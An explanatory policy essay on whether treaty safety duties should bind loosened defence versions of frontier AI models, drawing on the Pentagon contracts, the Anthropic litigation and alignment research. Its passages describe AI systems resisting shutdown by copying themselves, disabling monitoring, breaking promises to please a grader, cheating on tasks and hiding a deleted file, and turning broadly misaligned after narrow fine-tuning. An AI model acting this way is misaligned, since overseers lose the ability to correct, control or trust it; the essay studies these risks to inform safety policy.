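# Should treaty safety duties still bind an AI model when a defence customer gets a loosened version?

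## What would it mean for a safety duty to follow a model's weights?

AI companies supply the same underlying models to the public and to defence ministries. The ministry's copy may refuse fewer requests, run with fewer automatic checks, or come with a contract that permits more. Some governments want international rules for the most capable models, often called frontier models. Such rules might require a company to test a model before release, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The drafters of such a treaty have to decide whether those duties still apply to the ministry's copy.

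No binding treaty on the safety of frontier models is in force, so nobody has yet had to decide whether a safety duty follows a model's weights. Some people think certain dangers, above all losing control of an AI system, lie in the trained model itself and are present in every copy. Others think safety depends on who uses the model, for what, and with what protections, so a version unfit for a public website may be acceptable on a closed military network.

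### Weights, base models and versions

A modern AI model is a very large neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers in that chain are the model's weights. Developers set them through training rather than by hand. Training starts with roughly random weights. It runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps with new batches for weeks or months.

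Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. As a result, engineers can sometimes find a pattern in the weights that goes with a certain input or output, but they cannot say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, or edit the weights by hand to give it a particular goal. People mostly have to run a model and watch it to find out what it will do, which is why so many proposed safety duties require testing.

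Once training ends, a model's weights are a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run the model without its maker's help, and it works as well in a ministry's data centre as in the company's own.

A company can make several models from one trained model by training its weights further on smaller sets of examples, each chosen for a purpose such as polite customer service or the analysis of intelligence reports. The base model is the trained model from which the company makes both its civilian and its government versions. (Engineers often use the term more narrowly, for a model that has had only its first and largest round of training.) If the base model's weights are *W*, further training adds a correction to them, so that the civilian version has weights *W* + *c* and the government version *W* + *g*. The corrections are usually small compared with *W*, and both versions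 keep most of what the network learned in the long first round of training, including chemistry, programming and any unwanted behaviour.

The intuition that duties should follow the weights rests on this shared *W*. But a small change in the weights can change behaviour a lot, since a short round of training on the right examples may be enough to make a model accept requests it used to decline. Two versions with a common ancestor behave alike in many ways, but testing is needed to find out which ones.

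### Where the protections sit

Suppose someone asks a public chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The request may first go through a classifier, a separate and usually smaller program that scores messages for danger and blocks those above a set score. Such classifiers are live safeguards, meaning software outside the weights that monitors or blocks requests and answers while the model runs. If the request gets past the classifier, the model will probably decline, because the company trained it on many examples of declining. This refusal behaviour is stored in the weights. The company also has a usage policy, the contract terms that set out what a customer may use the model for. The user broke those terms by asking, and the company can close the account.

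When a company copies a model's weights to another network, the copy keeps its refusal behaviour until somebody trains it away. The classifiers are separate from the weights, so somebody has to install them on the new network. The usage policy still applies on paper, but it doesn't block anything while the model is running. Enforcing it depends on people learning of a breach and acting on it, and the company's staff may have no way to learn of one on a classified network.

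A "loosened" model can therefore be one of several things. The company may have retrained it to refuse less, supplied the same weights it uses for the public but without the classifiers, or changed only the contract. In the last two cases, the government and civilian versions have identical weights, so any danger that lies purely in the weights is the same too.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally does using a model as a tool. For example, a man with a grudge and no laboratory training might persuade a chatbot to guide him through growing a dangerous pathogen, then follow its instructions.

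Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Suppose a company sets a model to keep a computer network running. When an engineer schedules the model for shutdown, the model, still working on its task, disables the shutdown command and copies itself to another server. Nobody asked it to do this, so there is no wrongdoer whose account the company could close. If a model misreads a satellite photograph and an analyst corrects it, that is an ordinary mistake rather than loss of control, because people are still in control of the model.

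Scher and colleagues make much the same distinction. Most of the large-scale risks they list come from AI as an increasingly capable tool, and they treat systems that do not remain passive tools separately. European regulators want companies to look for both kinds of risk. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models directs developers of the riskiest ones to assess four dangers by default. Two of these, help with weapons of mass destruction and help with cyberattacks, are mainly misuse risks. The third, harmful manipulation, could be either kind. The fourth is loss of control, which the code defines as humans losing the ability to control, modify or shut down a model.

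The distinction matters more for a defence customer than for most. Refusals mainly guard against misuse, and they suit a company that knows almost nothing about its users. A defence ministry is a known customer whose staff may have lawful reasons to study nerve agents or write attack software, so the same refusals can obstruct its work. It is much harder to see why a ministry would want a model that resists being switched off. That does not prove that duties should follow the weights, because how much damage such a model could do depends on what it is connected to and who is monitoring it. The two concerns can also overlap, since an officer who orders a model to hide its activity from auditors is misusing it and may end up with a system that the officer's own superiors cannot readily stop.

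### What a duty can attach to

A legal duty needs an object, and for AI models drafters have at least four to choose from.

A safety duty can attach to the training run. It then begins before the model exists, and the developer might have to notify an authority, obtain permission or stay under a limit. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, for example, would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Such a duty covers both civilian and military versions, because one large run produces the base model for both. But the later run that turns the base model into a government version is normally far smaller, so it could fall below a size limit if measured on its own.

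A duty can also attach to a set of weights. It can require testing them, guarding the file against theft, keeping a register of copies, and reporting any dangerous tendencies found. The duty lasts as long as the file exists, even if nobody is running the model.

If a safety duty attaches to a deployment, it applies to the running model and the users, tasks, connected tools, network and human supervision around it. Such duties include keeping classifiers on, storing logs and ensuring that a named person can halt the system. The same weights running in two places are two deployments, and each can carry different duties.

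Finally, a duty can attach to a use. Bruun and colleagues report that, in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, most states agree that the level of human control needed to use such weapons lawfully depends on the context of use. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This simpler duty covers any software and sets no conditions on how a model is trained or tested.

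### One company, two versions, three rules

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a base model and makes two versions of it. Version C is for the public. It refuses to help with weapons and cyberattacks, runs on the company's own servers alongside classifiers, and has a usage policy that forbids military work. Version G is for a defence ministry. The company has trained it further to refuse less, as some real government versions do, and has delivered the weights for use on an offline classified network. The ministry decides which live safeguards to run there, and the company's engineers cannot see G's prompts or responses.

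Now suppose that the company's home state and the ministry's have both joined a safety treaty. The treaty requires tests of every covered model for dangerous abilities and for any tendency to resist correction. It also requires protection of the weights against theft, safeguards that work while the model is in use, and reports of serious incidents to an international body. Version C clearly falls under the treaty. Which of these duties follow the model when the customer is a defence ministry?

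A weights rule is a treaty rule under which safety duties bind every copy and derivative of a covered model, whoever runs it. G is a derivative, so all of the duties bind it. This need not outlaw G. A version that refuses less can still comply with a duty to test the model and report the results, but a duty to decline all requests for help with weapons would put G in breach from the start. The burden on the ministry therefore depends heavily on how the drafters word each duty. They would also have to define "derivative". Further training of the same weights clearly produces one. A new model that somebody trains from scratch on C's answers is harder to classify, because it has none of C's weights yet may share much of C's behaviour.

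A context rule makes the duties depend on the use or the user, so that a defence deployment can fall outside them. It usually does this through a carve-out, a clause that takes certain actors, uses or items out of a treaty's scope. A carve-out for defence ministries would exempt a ministry that uses G to draft letters about pensions, but not a private contractor that uses C, in breach of the company's terms, to plan a missile test. A carve-out for military uses would exempt the contractor but not the ministry. Where G is exempt, the ministry may still have strict safety rules of its own, perhaps stricter than the treaty's, but other states have no treaty right to insist on them.

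The split rule is a middle option in which some duties follow the weights and others depend on the deployment context. For instance, drafters might still require every copy to be tested for resistance to correction and protected against theft, but let the ministry choose the classifiers used on a classified network. The rule's effect then depends on which duties follow the weights, and that is partly a technical question.

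The rules differ in what they require when the company finds a fault in one version. Suppose that six months after release its engineers discover that C sometimes switches off monitoring software that slows down its work. G comes from the same base model and may have the same tendency, though the extra training may have removed it or made it worse. Under a weights rule, somebody has to test G and report what they find. Under a context rule with a defence carve-out, a sensible company would warn the ministry, but the treaty does not require it to, or require anyone to tell other states. Under the split rule just described, the test is compulsory and the ministry still chooses its own monitoring software. The drafters would have to decide separately whether a report must leave the classified network.

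### Where treaty efforts stand

The closest thing to a binding global text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not the testing of frontier models. It is not in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU.

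On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain hopes to agree the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Under it, people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check developers' work, and the technology would stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement does not mention defence customers. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*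 (2026).

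## What is loosened when a defence ministry gets its own version?

Version G is hypothetical, but governments already use their own versions of commercial models. Some details of the American ones have become public through a court case, released contracts and the companies' own statements. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok.

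The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts also provide for "iterative refinement" of the models for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That could mean training the models further, or only improving the instructions and software around them without changing their weights.

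The four suppliers seem to have made different choices about training, live safeguards and usage policy, and there is much better evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI than about Google and xAI.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic calls its government models Claude Gov, and they are the best documented of the four. The department has used them since March 2025.

Anthropic changed the training for its Claude Gov models. In its 2025 announcement, it wrote that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and presented this as an improvement for the customer, along with a better grasp of defence documents and of languages that matter to national security. That is reasonable, since a model trained for the public may well treat a document marked secret as something it should not discuss, which makes it of little use to an analyst whose job is to read such documents. But the change in training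 almost certainly means that Claude Gov's weights differ from those of the commercial model.

The announcement does not give the size of the difference. It mentions fewer refusals only for classified material, which leaves open whether Claude Gov also answers more questions about, say, nerve agents. Anthropic said the models went through the same safety testing as its other models but published no results with the announcement, so outsiders cannot check what the tests found.

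The facts about the live safeguards and the usage policy are better established, because both came up in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin listed the facts that neither side disputed. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for prompts. The monitor cannot block anything or affect what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Lin does not say whether anyone in the department looks at them. If nobody does, the monitor makes no practical difference until someone investigates and reviews the records.

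The usage policy for defence work was also looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin described these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot enforce them technically or directly see how the department uses the model. The contract is also indirect, because the partner companies whose platforms carry Claude Gov were the parties that agreed to the policy.

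These facts come largely from written declarations that Anthropic filed and the government did not rebut. They are stronger evidence than a press release, because the government had lawyers and a motive to contest them, but weaker than an inspection, and no outside inspector has published one.

Some controls on Claude Gov are tighter than those on the public model. Only people who work in classified environments can use Claude Gov. The department's staff and outside cloud providers test a new Claude model before the department approves it for operations. Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret facility clearance. So the government version drops protections against unknown members of the public and adds some that suit a known customer. But a monitor that cannot intervene would probably not satisfy a treaty that required working safeguards during use.

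### OpenAI and the "minimal refusal rates" clause

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to supply models for the department's classified networks. It gave its account of the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it published the next day and expanded on 2 March. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field, such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI operates its own "safety stack", including classifiers it can update, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work alongside the government. The company wrote that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

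If this is accurate, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, kept control of the live safeguards. OpenAI made roughly the same comparison, writing that other companies had cut back their guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The undisputed facts about Claude Gov partly support this, but they don't show that Anthropic left out safety training. OpenAI's statement also has a gap. OpenAI wrote that its classifiers help it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, which is not quite the same as blocking a request before the model answers.

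The company's red lines are no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it published is weaker. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Stricter language added in March bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought on the open market. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

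OpenAI argues that the contract locks in surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so later policy changes could not loosen it. In the published passages, the only department policy with a version date is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and the reference to "Department policy" is undated. The rest of the contract may settle the point, but OpenAI seems more confident than the published text justifies.

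A second set of documents complicates the account of OpenAI's training. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports on an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, labelled P00003. The update required OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

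OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A department spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. That claim is narrower than OpenAI's because it does not cover contracts that have since been replaced.

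The Intercept is the only source for the documents, and it has disclosed that it has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. But Evans, on the other side, said that the department proposed the wording, which in effect confirms the important fact that the department had asked for a model that rarely refuses. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever promised to supply one. The mistaken-draft explanation is plausible, since offices do release the wrong file, and the signed version would settle the matter quickly.

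Even if OpenAI did agree, the clause would not necessarily contradict its February statement. A company can give a model safety training, still train it to refuse very little, and run classifiers alongside it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the wording probably meant "little or no safeguards" on the model. Her reading goes further than the definition, which covers refusals but not live safeguards. The released text also gives no number for "minimal", which could mean refusing one request in a thousand or refusing as seldom as OpenAI can manage.

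### Google and xAI

Google and xAI also agreed to put their models on classified networks after the department fell out with Anthropic. According to press reports, Google's deal requires it to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If the reports are right, the deal goes further than a permissive usage policy, because the government could have the live safeguards weakened. The public contract papers neither confirm nor rule out such a clause. It would be in Google's contract for classified networks, which is one of the contracts The Intercept was still waiting for when it published.

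According to the papers already released, Google was to advise the department by leading seminars on "responsible AI" and briefing it on how adversaries use the technology. All four companies were also to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. These details don't show which safeguards run on the department's copy.

The Intercept noted that OpenAI's February contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government fully redacted, and that the released Google and xAI documents have no such section. The comparison is limited because only OpenAI's document is a contract for classified networks. Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions, and its reporting describes no safeguard specific to Grok.

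| Supplier | Training | Live safeguards | Usage policy | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuses less with classified material; by how much is unknown | Records risk scores but cannot block; Anthropic cannot see the scores | Looser than the public policy, with bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic's announcement for training; undisputed facts in the district court for the rest |
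| OpenAI | Company says it supplies no "guardrails off" models; the department sought "minimal refusal rates" | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, in the cloud only | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI's own statement; contract papers from The Intercept, whose status is disputed |
| Google | Unknown | Reported duty to adjust filters at the government's request | Classified-network terms unreleased | Press reports, with no contract text to confirm them |
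| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Classified-network terms unreleased | Partial contract papers from The Intercept |

### The "any lawful use" instruction

In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that fell in early July.

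On its face, this concerns only the contract and does not require any company to retrain a model or switch off a classifier. But contract terms, training and classifiers are hard to separate in practice, because a user is no better off when the model refuses a lawful request than when the contract forbids it. A department that has won the right to any lawful use therefore has a reason to ask for fewer refusals too. The P00003 wording, whatever its legal status, suggests that the department did ask. The memorandum also addresses training directly in one place, where Hegseth ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with objectively truthful answers.

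Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for future purchases, which leaves little time to make a government version and test it separately. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must clear away "blockers", and set up a monthly board with power to waive requirements that are not in statute. The reasoning was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth was openly accepting some of the risk that a safety treaty would try to reduce.

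An "any lawful use" clause stops the supplier from adding its own limits but leaves the law's limits in place. If the United States joined a treaty that bound defence models and gave it effect in domestic law, a use that broke the treaty would be unlawful, and the clause would not cover it. If the treaty had a defence carve-out, the clause would leave the department free of both the treaty's limits and the supplier's. The wording of any carve-out therefore matters more as more suppliers accept the clause.

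### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

In the autumn of 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department wanted all usage restrictions removed. According to facts the district court treated as undisputed, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, partly because it said Claude was not safe for either use.

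On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility that the department might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

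Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI signed its classified deal that same day. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts have reached opposite results. In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the first statute, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage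 or subvert a national security system, did not apply to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. It had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already delivered, and argued instead that a future version might be tampered with before delivery. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

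The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld Claude's exclusion under it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary from a little-known site, quotes the reasoning at some length. The majority held that the law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whichever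 company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and receiving the label.

Both cases are still open. The docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page shows that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed against Lin's provisional order of March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Of the two designations, only the one under the 2018 act stands for now.

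The dispute was about the usage policy. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and did not call it unsafe. In April the government was still talking to the company about working together on Mythos, a newer and more powerful model. We can therefore learn very little from the dispute about whether the weights are dangerous, but more about who can keep a safety limit in place. A supplier can keep a limit in its contract only while the customer accepts it, and a customer as large as the Pentagon can make insisting on the limit very expensive. Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the full set of measures took effect.

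The D.C. Circuit's reading could apply to training as well as contracts. If shaping a model's behaviour through training can count as manipulating it, whatever the motive, then a company that trains its next government version to refuse certain lawful requests may run the same legal risk. This is an extrapolation, since the exclusion the court upheld followed a refused contract term. A rehearing could also remove the basis for it. Still, the company would be much safer if it could point to a treaty duty that its own government had accepted.

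### What is still classified or redacted

For a treaty, the most important missing information is how much the training changed. None of these documents gives a refusal rate for any government version or lists the subjects on which it answers more freely. They also include no test results comparing a government version with its civilian counterpart, so they cannot show whether the extra training affected anything besides refusals, such as a tendency to resist correction. Anthropic, the department and the cloud providers have all tested Claude Gov in some form, so some of the evidence presumably exists on closed networks.

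Much of the OpenAI contract is missing too. The 27 February version has the same heading about refining "Mission Models" as P00003, but the government redacted all the text beneath it, so readers cannot check the claim by OpenAI and the department that the wording on refusals is gone. The redacted "System Oversight" section may describe who runs the classifiers and what happens when one of them flags a request. Those details would confirm or undercut OpenAI's public account. The Intercept also reports that OpenAI did not provide the full contract when asked.

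How the department uses the models is also largely secret. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of that war, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. If a treaty required the supplier to report serious incidents, a supplier in Anthropic's position would often be unable to do so because it would not know about them.

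## Does a model that refuses less also become harder to control?

Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less, and the Department of War asked OpenAI for models that hardly refuse at all. A model that refuses fewer requests could be more likely than before to disable its monitoring or copy itself to another server, less likely, or just as likely.

Treaty drafters would want to know how loosening a model affects these tendencies. If it leaves them unchanged, inspectors can learn most of what they need by testing the civilian version. If it makes them worse, the government version needs more thorough testing than the civilian one, and an exemption for it would be hard to defend. If it reduces them, the ministry has a safety argument for its version as well as a practical one.

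An experiment could settle the matter. Testers would run the civilian version (*W* + *c*) and the government version (*W* + *g*) on the same tasks, without filters, and record how often each evades monitoring, exceeds its permissions or conceals what it did. If *r* is that rate, they want to know

*r*(*W* + *g*) − *r*(*W* + *c*)

which is zero if loosening changes nothing, positive if it makes the model harder to control and negative if it makes the model easier to control. They would also need a third copy that had gone through just as much further training on material unrelated to refusals. Otherwise they could not tell whether a difference came from the loosening or simply from more training. Nobody appears to have published an experiment this complete, so most of the evidence concerns other models.

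### Filters and contracts do not change the weights

The experiment is necessary only when a company has changed the weights. If a model attempts something dangerous in a fraction *r* of its runs, and filters stop a fraction *s* of those attempts, then dangerous actions get through in *r*(1 − *s*) of runs. Removing the filters sets *s* to zero but doesn't change the model, so *r* stays the same. With *r* at 1% and *s* at 90%, dangerous actions would rise from one run in a thousand to one in a hundred. A wider contract changes neither number directly, but the customer may then use the model for tasks where *r* is higher.

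The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relied on this distinction when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises that AISI ran with the model's cyber classifiers off, to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A customer who received the same weights without the classifiers would be running the set-up that AISI tested.

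Filters can also be left off by accident. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapons filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Testing the weights would not have revealed it, so if a treaty relied on filters, someone would have to check that they were running.

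### Tendencies that both versions inherit

Much of a base model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. One danger is that the model learns to satisfy the grader instead of doing what its developers intended. Both aims usually produce the same behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

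*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, took four snapshots, from early to late, of one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run included no safety training. They then trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, about what the grader rewards and what somebody else wants. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. A second copy's documents swapped these two preferences.

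If *R* is the share of answers that use double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit *R*(grader wants double, leadership single) − logit *R*(grader wants single, leadership double)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure sensitive even when a style is already very common or very rare.

The researchers made 36 copies of each snapshot, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap grew from the early to the late snapshots whenever the grader was one of the pair, but changed little otherwise. This makes it unlikely that the later snapshots had simply become more responsive to anything they read. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but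 smaller and mixed on the other two.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the exercise with honesty. In this test the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and must then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time. Switching from the honesty documents to the task documents therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 late in training, but only by about two early on. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

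The late snapshot also broke its promise roughly 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on what it had learned about the grader, which is a bad property in a model that will work where nobody is grading it.

If such a tendency forms in the run that produces *W*, every version starts with it, and a defence contract does not remove it. This is the best evidence so far that some control problems arise before the civilian and government versions split. But the snapshots had no safety training, and a company would normally add some before release, so it matters where the government version branches off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the main Claude Gov model of the time as a lightly retrained variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a finished commercial model. Claude Gov therefore started with any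 benefits of that model's safety training. A company that branched off earlier would have to repeat the safety training.

Højmark and colleagues also describe reward-seeking as something that depends on the kind of task, not a fixed trait of the model. Their evidence comes from coding and a few honesty tests. A model might do what it imagines a grader would reward when it writes software but not when it summarises intelligence reports, so testers would need to try both.

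### How far apart commercial models are

Models differ widely in how often they cheat, even when they come from the same company. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan lists the test under loss of control and reports each of 20 models' cheating rates, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. It also describes an agent assigned to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

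The worst rate is almost 80 times the best. Companies' training choices probably account for much of that range, so the extra training for a government version could plausibly change the rate substantially too. The tracker cannot show whether it does, because Gray Swan tests commercial releases, not the versions on classified networks. The scenarios also involve everyday work. An agent that cheats when it tidies a file store has ignored its instructions, but that is much less serious than resisting shutdown.

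The tracker also cannot separate the effect of refusals from everything else a company does. Gray Swan also found that a single attempt to break through a model's safeguards against chemical weapons requests succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Astra, which had the firmer safeguards, also cheated less. This does not show that weaker refusals cause cheating, because the two models come from different companies, and a company that takes more care over one problem may well take more care over the other.

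### When narrow training has broad effects

Further training can also create tendencies that the original model did not have. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. When they then asked the model eight selected open questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Copies trained on secure code did not change in this way, so the effect depended on the content of the examples, not just on further training.

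Other researchers soon found the same effect elsewhere. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews this work, including 2025 experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports produced broad misalignment in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In one case the researchers needed only a "rank-1" correction, the simplest kind of change to a table of weights. Such a correction has one adjustable number for each row and one for each column, instead of one for each entry, so a table of 5,000 by 5,000 needs 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

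The size of *g* is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Anthropic's own rule partly accounts for this. Anthropic expects almost every newly trained model to need a fresh alignment check, because small amounts of training can change alignment significantly. It exempts "patch" runs that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute, but only if there is good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviours of interest. A treaty that copied the 5% limit without the second condition would have a serious gap.

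The effect can be large in a fairly capable model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The fall in honesty is more worrying for control, since operators often depend on a model's own account of what it has done. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran, which cut misaligned answers to between 20% and 25% and raised the honesty score well above its original level.

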